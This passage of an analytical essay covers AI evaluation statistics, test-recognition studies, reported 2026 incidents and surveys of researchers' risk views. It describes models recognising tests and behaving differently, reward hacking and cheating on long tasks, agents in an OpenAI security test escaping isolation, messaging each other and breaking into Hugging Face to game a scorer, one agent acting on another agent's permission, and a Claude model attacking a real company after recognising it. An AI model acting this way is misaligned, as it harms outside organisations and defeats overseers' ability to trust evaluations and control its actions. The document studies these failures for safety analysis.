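Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, this gives

*p ≈ 3/n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million trials. If a person took a minute to judge each answer, the test would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic judge is faster, but if it detects only half of the failures, the testers need 6 million trials. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a billion uses a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

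The bound also applies to ordinary programs, but it is valid only if the trials are representative of real use. Cloudflare's program would have passed any number of tests on days when the clock ran normally. Suppose that a model never fails on 99% of its real uses, which resemble the test, but fails once in 100 on the remaining 1%, which the test left out. It could pass 3 million trials and still fail once in every 10,000 uses, a hundred times more often than the test suggested. Distribution shift therefore makes the calculation invalid, however many trials the testers run. They should also start counting again after retraining, because the model has changed.

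A low average failure rate is less reassuring when some users are hostile, because they can choose inputs that make the system fail. An attacker who finds one harmful request that works can send it repeatedly, even if ordinary users would almost never write it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models that anyone can download, then repeated the requests with four changes to the surrounding description. In 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording, the change made a statistically significant difference to how often the model complied. One fairly small model complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was described as hypothetical. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers. A simple keyword search missed nearly all of these effects, finding only one significant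 difference among the 140 combinations.

### Models that cheat on tests

Testers also need to recognise failures, and reward hacking makes this harder. OpenAI describes a model tasked with recreating a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The submission would have passed a test that checked only whether the package worked.

Cheating may be common on long tasks. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a model completes half of such tasks and cheats in 16% of those successes, it completes 42% of the tasks without cheating. Ordinary programs can also pass badly designed tests, but they do not usually search for new ways to pass them while the test is running.

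### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models which of 500 transcripts came from tests and which from ordinary use. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training to follow instructions improved the scores more than size did.

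Much of this ability came from learning what test questions look like. The researchers also used 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like test questions and some tests looked like casual conversation. On these, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well before did about as well as chance.

It is also less clear that recognising a test makes a model behave better. On average, the 35 models complied with 18% of the harmful requests. The figure fell to 13.2% when researchers told the models that a grader would assess the answer, but it was lower still, at 12.2%, when researchers told them that the situation was real. These results show that safety scores depend on the apparent setting, but not that models are generally safer in tests than in use.

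In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six open models on 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the difference in activity as a detector to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. In every model, the detector scored above 0.7 at the best layer. The conversations and the test questions came from different collections, so differences in style may again explain some of this result.

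The models rarely mentioned the test. Another language model read 3,000 outputs from each and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal for a prompt had almost no correlation with what the model wrote in response. But when the researchers strengthened the signal in some of the models, those models wrote about being tested more often. A tester who only reads what a model writes could therefore miss information that affects its behaviour.

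The largest model in either study has 49 billion parameters, and the most advanced commercial models may be considerably better at this. Heidari and colleagues mention one such model that so often wrote about being tested that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment. That decision was sensible, because if a model avoids a certain failure whenever it recognises a test, 3 million clean trials don't measure how often it will fail in use.

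### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

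OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed:

- **Reward hacking.** The agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online.
- **Persistence.** They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.
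- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents working on different tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work.
- **Adopting other agents' goals.** One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised an action, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to the intended method, and that the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack still joined in quickly. A minority refused or objected. The attack was pointless, because the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around.

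The company had made mistakes of its own. It ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers and without its monitors of the models' reasoning. Staff on one team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how important this was. They repaired the damage and allowed the tests to resume a few days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these missed warnings its headline. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by security specialists at the advisory firm IANS, also emphasised gaps in monitoring and governance.

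OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. These figures support the view that known precautions would have been enough, but both come from the company's own tests after the event, and by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. A hundredfold reduction also might not be enough, because if 700 attackers became seven, one could still find a weakness and share it with other agents.

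No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of the safeguards or of how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Their central findings are well supported by messages and transcripts, but they warn that their AI assistants may have made errors or described the agents too charitably.

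### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who read 10,000 of the runs at random would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

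Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so the models had not escaped from a closed environment. The instructions did not limit where the models could look for the answer. Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to notice, and the earliest incident had happened in April, about three months before the review.

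This resembles the Cloudflare fault, because in each case people built a system on an assumption that turned out to be false. But a conventional program with a false assumption will usually do the same thing whenever the same conditions arise. The three Claude models responded in different ways when they came across evidence that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued.
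- Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded wrongly that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That reasonably describes the open connection, since the models at first had good reason to believe that everything was part of the exercise, but it fits Opus 4.7's later conduct less well. Anthropic itself acknowledges that Mythos 5 went to lengths that would have been unacceptable even if its targets had been simulated, though it says only that the behaviour fell "short of ideal".

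The newest model behaved best, which is mildly encouraging. But the three models faced different situations, so Anthropic rightly warns against treating the incidents as an experiment. The incidents also show another danger of test recognition, which is that a model that behaves well in reality but less carefully in simulations can do real harm if it mistakes reality for a simulation.

### Process failures and model conduct

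| Incident | Process failures | Model conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | safeguards and monitors not in use; May warning not passed on; tests resumed too soon; flaws in the isolation | cheating; refusal to give up; unauthorised communication; adopting other agents' goals |
| Anthropic | internet connection left open; false information and no stated limits in the instructions; too little monitoring | one model continued after recognising a real target; another reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |

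Some failures involve faults in both the model and the process. The designers of the test used by OpenAI estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Giving an agent an impossible task and no good way to stop is a mistake in the process, but breaking into another company is still a bad response to it. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. People designed that training, so in a sense all of the model's faults originated in the process.

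It is more useful to separate the causes that the companies could have removed with existing methods from those they could not. They could have checked the internet connection, run the monitors and passed on the warning. But nobody has a reliable way to make a model stop whenever it detects that it is exceeding its authority. OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks and stop safely. This may work, but a model that stops too readily would also leave unfinished difficult tasks that it could solve, and developers would have to test for that.

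### What each side had expected

Neither side had made a forecast precise enough to score, but both had described the kinds of failure they expected.

Engineers who distrust opaque models expected accidents when people left out external checks or made false assumptions about a system's surroundings. Anthropic's incidents fit this description very well, and the Hugging Face attack fits much of it. The commenter who answered Manheim was right that a safe design should prevent messages between models, but he was too confident that competent engineers would prevent them. OpenAI's engineers meant to keep the agents apart and tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

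Unlike a broken aircraft sensor or most other failed components, a learned model can search for weaknesses in the system that checks it. Engineers can still respond by treating the model as they would a hostile employee, and computer security already has methods for that. But when 1,200 agents pool their discoveries, the others can exploit a weakness that one finds, so the risks they pose are not independent.

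People who worry about misalignment expected capable systems to find unintended ways of scoring well. They also expected that a system could understand why an action was wrong and still take it, as Russell had argued against Brooks. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did both. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

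Other details fit that view less well. Russell describes a machine that protects its own objective, but some of these agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The incidents are strong evidence that models will break rules to complete a task, but weaker evidence that they have lasting ambitions.

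Better information about training would help settle how far these failures resemble software faults. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether misconduct comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies address the underlying causes. If OpenAI could trace the July attack to a few rewards, as it traced the goblins, and remove the behaviour without affecting anything else, the engineering view would be much stronger. So far OpenAI has found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during training that contributed to the model. It thinks the communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams.

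## What AI researchers believe about the risk and the priority

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want society to give safety research a higher priority, and most think there is at least a small chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. When one team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible because the questions were different, but people cite the first two as evidence that the field is alarmed and the third as evidence that it is not.

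### Whether safety research should have a higher priority

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. In 2022 the group wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

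A random subset of participants answered the question "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with its current priority. In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents answered "more" or "much more", as did 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The rise after 2016 is too large to be chance. The 2022 figure has a sampling error of nearly six points either way, so it is effectively the same as the 2023 figure.

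A separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues also gave 68%. They invited 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. Zhang's team changed the wording of many questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the change in opinion seems to have happened by 2019, well before ChatGPT.

The AI Impacts question defines safety research as any AI research that aims mainly to minimise risks rather than to improve capabilities. Its examples include research on long-term existential risk, formal verification, making models easier to interpret, and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI. In 2023 half of the respondents saw a further example about measuring and reducing bias, but adding it made no significant difference to the answers. This is AI safety in the broad sense, so an engineer who wants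 better external checks, a critic who wants more work on discrimination, and someone who fears extinction could all answer "more".

Respondents were also not asked how much more. When they answered in 2023, narrow safety research made up about 1.5% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences, compared with 8.3% so far in 2026. A researcher who thought 5% was about right would have answered "more" then and might answer "less" now. As in the AAAI survey, respondents were not asked what they would give up in exchange.

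In another question, Grace and colleagues did ask respondents to compare alignment with other problems in AI. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This last comparison is closer to the decision a funder or department has to make, and it gives alignment much weaker support than the 70% figure seems to give safety.

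### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about the worst outcomes. The most general was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. A minority of researchers gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean well above the median.

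A second version of the question asked about the same outcome when it is caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome in the general question. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any individual's. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

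Another question seems to have had the opposite effect. Grace and colleagues told all participants to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, with human extinction as its example, received a mean of 9%. This is well below 16.2%, even though the category is wider and participants had to assume that very powerful AI would arrive. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably left less for the worst one.

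AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that the survey team invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people invited by mistake. It also reports that on the general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

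Opinion changed much less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% answered 10% or more in 2023 and 51% in 2024. In 2024, 26% answered at least 25%.

Other groups have answered related questions, several of which Grace and colleagues review:

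| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5% |
| The same, through people's inability to control AI | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | median 10% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5% |
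| The same, with different wording | 524 AI researchers, 2019 | median 2% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | median 3% |
| The same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | median 0.38% |
| Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 327 language-processing researchers, 2022 | 36% agree |

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave a median estimate about an eighth of the AI experts'. The sample of experts was so small, though, that the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 0.5% to 10%.

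"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the experts need not believe that figure. Their percentages are not comparable with estimates of extinction risk, because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

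### What researchers worry about most

In a survey in June and July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint repository, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They avoided probabilities because they think that asking for the chance of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other concerns.

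The survey team invited 99,516 authors. The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 3,718 wrote a response to the question. The team sorted the responses by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
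| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The headline figure of 3% covers only existential risk. Answers about AI making important decisions without being aligned with human interests, or about the gradual disempowerment of humanity, fell outside this category. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, but some answers belong to more than one row, so the combined share for these worries is between 4% and 12%. That is a minority, but even the most common worry in the survey reached only 10.6%.

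Some answers under "malicious use" may also concern catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific case. She sorted most of the answers herself, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Her subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the survey shows what researchers worry about most, and they can also be seriously concerned about a risk they don't put first.

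### How the answers fit together

A researcher could be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and also think there is a 5% chance that it will lead to human extinction. She might name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is already happening, and want more safety research partly to make chatbots more truthful. Her answers would raise the misinformation figure in O'Donovan's survey, match the median in Grace's, and put her among the 70% who want safety research to have a higher priority.

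Grace and colleagues' results suggest that many researchers think like this. In 2023 they asked 1,345 participants how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, just below bias. So when the survey asked about concern instead of probability, the order was much like the one O'Donovan and colleagues found. The two surveys' best-known results therefore probably differ more because of the questions than because of the people who answered.

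The typical survey respondent takes the danger seriously but doesn't rank it first. Most AI researchers don't seem to think extinction is practically impossible, since 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Only 3% named preventing extinction, and that share would probably be far higher if most of them thought it should come before everything else.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. A researcher could hold the majority view and still see a 5% chance of disaster, if the other 95% looked very good. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

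### Who answered and who did not

At least 80% of the people invited to each of these surveys did not take part. The effect on a result depends on how different their opinions are. If a fraction *r* of those invited respond, a share *a* of the respondents hold some view, and a share *b* of the others hold it, then the share among everyone invited is

*r × a + (1 − r) × b*.

For the 2023 question on safety research, 15% of those invited responded, and 70% of respondents wanted more. A majority of everyone invited therefore wanted more as long as more than about 46.5% of non-respondents did. The conclusion would be wrong only if non-respondents were more than 23 percentage points less favourable than respondents, which is possible but would be a big difference. In O'Donovan's survey, fewer than 4% of those invited answered the question about worries, so if 10% of the others had existential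 risk as their main worry, the figure for everyone invited would be almost 10%.

To attract people with no special interest in the risks, Grace and colleagues offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and their invitation said only that it was about the future of AI progress. Of those who took part, 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The team also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Neither difference seems to matter much, because academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate of extinction risk, and seniority had little effect on the answers. But these checks cannot show whether respondents and non-respondents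 with similar careers have different opinions.

The Harvard event shows how strong self-selection can be. People who chose to attend a public discussion of existential risk gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions other reasons for the gap, including slightly different wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

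The surveys probably under-represent employees of the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio, because AI Impacts finds participants through their publications and these companies have been publishing less. Some of these employees are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at no less than 10%. But the non-profit that filmed the interviews found people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they are not representative and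 include too many members of safety teams.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. This is consistent with the agreement between industry and academia in the larger surveys, because most industry researchers do not work at the few companies building the most advanced models.

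All the large surveys also came before the incidents of summer 2026. A poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 is one of the few taken since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of more than nine points either way. The poll therefore doesn't show a large change in opinion, though it could easily have missed a moderate one.

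### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that might explain the range of opinions. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and had 111 participants, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. Ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship he belonged to.

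He found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. This resembles the disagreement about whether AI is ordinary software, so someone's view of the risk may depend largely on what they think AI is.

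Field also tested whether participants knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, which includes Russell's point that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Participants who were more familiar with the ideas tended to be more concerned. For example, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

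Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. His evidence for this is weak. The strongest correlation he reports between knowing a safety concept and holding one of the key beliefs is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

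Another of his results suggests that the type of researcher matters more than knowledge of the arguments. Participants who knew about Markov random fields, an ordinary statistical technique, were more likely to think that highly advanced AI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, while knowing about the alignment problem or instrumental convergence had no statistically significant correlation with this view. The explanation is probably that people trained in traditional statistics know the technique and also doubt that current methods will lead to such AI, since learning the technique gives no reason to expect slow progress.

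Field came closest to testing cause and effect when he gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading does not make someone familiar with a literature, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

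When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. However, participants who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median chance of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led people to think about the subject, so this difference does not show that reflection makes estimates more accurate.

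Some of the disagreement may also be shallower than it appears. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of participants agreed with both. They may think the risk is real but overstated by the people best known for warning about it.

### How much weight these opinions deserve

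The surveys are good evidence that researchers cannot dismiss the danger as an elementary misunderstanding of AI, but poor evidence about its size. The respondents know how AI systems work, so if the fear rested on an obvious technical mistake, most of them would probably have put the chance close to zero. But few had spent much time on the risks. In a January 2024 news report, reposted by Jimmys Post as *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Katja Grace called the general belief in a risk that is not tiny "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". Her own data support this view, because the percentage changes so much with the wording of the question.

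Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. In 2023 the typical respondent expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect them to be able to do every job until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. Answers also changed with the form of the question. Respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities at fixed dates.

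Researchers have predicted AI progress both too late and too early. Respondents to a 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By September 2026, according to the L.A. Times, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The survey asked about machines working without human help, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast for mathematics looks much too slow. In the other direction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tendency to predict that human-level AI is about 15 to 25 years away, whenever the forecast is made, although the evidence for this tendency is limited.

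Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge. One expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% and another at 0.01%. The first would then give a safe century a probability of 95% and the second 99.99%, so a safe century would favour the second expert by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. A hundred years of evidence would hardly separate two estimates that differ by a factor of 500. A catastrophe would separate them more clearly, but too late for the result to be useful.

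Testing experts on questions that will be settled soon is more practical. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, measuring their accuracy as results come in, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. A good record of predictions about next year's AI systems would be a reason to take someone's views on the next decade more seriously. It would be weaker support for their views on extinction, which also depends on how governments and companies respond.

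Interests may affect the answers too. An engineer whose income depends on AI has a reason to play down the danger, and a safety researcher looking for grants has a reason to emphasise it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, interviewed in SMARTmania's report, encouraged people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The survey teams also have commitments. Open Philanthropy, which also funds safety research, helped fund the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues work on responsible innovation and criticise AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. Both teams published their questions, and there is no sign that either distorted the answers, but each team's choice of question helped to produce its survey's best-known result.

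The surveys' main weakness as a guide to research funding is that respondents estimated how large the risk is but not how much of it research would remove. The expected-value argument depends on both estimates. AI researchers know far more about which technical problems more work is likely to solve than about the chance of human extinction. A survey could ask them to divide a fixed research budget between alignment, robustness, work on present harms and everything else, and to estimate what each part would achieve.

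## Whether safety needs a share of its own, and what a larger one would buy

A researcher might object that safety and the rest of AI belong in the same budget. Civil engineers do not have a separate budget for making bridges stay up. If AI researchers treated safety the same way, it would be part of every project and might need no share of its own.

### The bridge argument

Stuart Russell compared AI research to civil engineering in a passage quoted on an online forum in *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*. He pointed out that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about "building bridges that don't fall down". He thought AI researchers should likewise take it for granted that a system has to do what people want.

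Russell added that designing such systems was a difficult unsolved problem and had not been on the research agenda, so he did not mean that safety would take care of itself. The forum answer uses his remark to support more safety funding, on the grounds that it would be strange to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure it does its job.

In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led a team on safe and robust AI at DeepMind, rejected the view that safety is a tax on useful work. He compared it to a seat belt, which a driver probably won't need for one kilometre but which makes arriving much more likely on a drive round the world. If the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 100,000 per kilometre, for example, it rises to about 33% over 40,000 kilometres.

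Kohli's technical argument is that developers specify the behaviour they want only in part, through examples, and hope that the model behaves as they intended in other cases. This is the problem of generalisation, which everyone in machine learning works on. Kohli therefore saw no sharp line between machine learning and robustness research, and he thought that work on capabilities generally improves safety too.

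The comparison with bridges is a good reason to make safety part of every AI project, but it doesn't follow that nobody should study safety full-time. Civil engineering has specialists in wind and earthquakes, whose results other engineers use, and DeepMind had specialist safety teams. The comparison is also limited because engineers know what load and wind a bridge has to withstand and how to calculate whether it will, while Kohli himself thought that specifying what people want from an AI system would be harder than verifying it.

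### What ordinary research already covers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides some evidence of how much safety research resembles ordinary engineering. It is the review of 383 papers that Kasirzadeh used to compare AI safety with older safety fields. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

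They sorted the remaining papers by the risk they addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

| Risk | Examples of what the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | models that fail on corrupted or wrongly labelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | opaque models and violations of privacy |
| System misspecification | wrong requirements and poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | goals that differ from human preferences |
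| Unsafe exploration | agents that do damage while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | hostile inputs and poisoned training data |
| Changing conditions | distribution shift |
| Undesirable behaviour | systems that modify themselves, resist correction or bypass their reward |

The papers most often developed practical algorithms and tested them on data. About 10% presented theoretical algorithms with proofs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to welcome people who do not worry about extinction, but still want research on existential risk to continue.

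The review's ranking partly reflects its search method, since a search of machine-learning papers for "robust" finds many about noisy data. By its own account, the review missed most preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on loss of control appears. Its search also ended before most of the recent growth in research on language-model safety. The review is therefore weak evidence about the present mix of research, but it does show that many researchers work on reliability without any special concern about catastrophe. These researchers were least likely to study systems that resist correction, which few product developers had to deal with in 2023.

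### What companies have reason to do

A company has a financial reason to fund safety research if it receives enough of the benefit. If a $10 million project would make a coding assistant more reliable and earn the company an extra $30 million, the company should fund it without any encouragement. Suppose another $10 million project would reduce the expected damage from loss of control by $1 billion, but only $5 million of that damage would fall on the company. The company would lose $5 million by funding the project, although society would gain a hundred times the project's cost. Rivals could also use any published results without paying for them.

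Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction when Wiblin asked him about Kohli's views, in an exchange that Bensinger (2019) posted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano agreed that making AI do what people want is closely connected with making it more capable, but he separated the failures that make a product useless from those that threaten civilisation in the long run. An assistant that misunderstands its user is a poor product, so companies will try to fix it. A much more capable assistant might understand its user perfectly and still not be trying to help. Christiano worried more about this second failure and thought companies could make money from AI in the short term without solving it.

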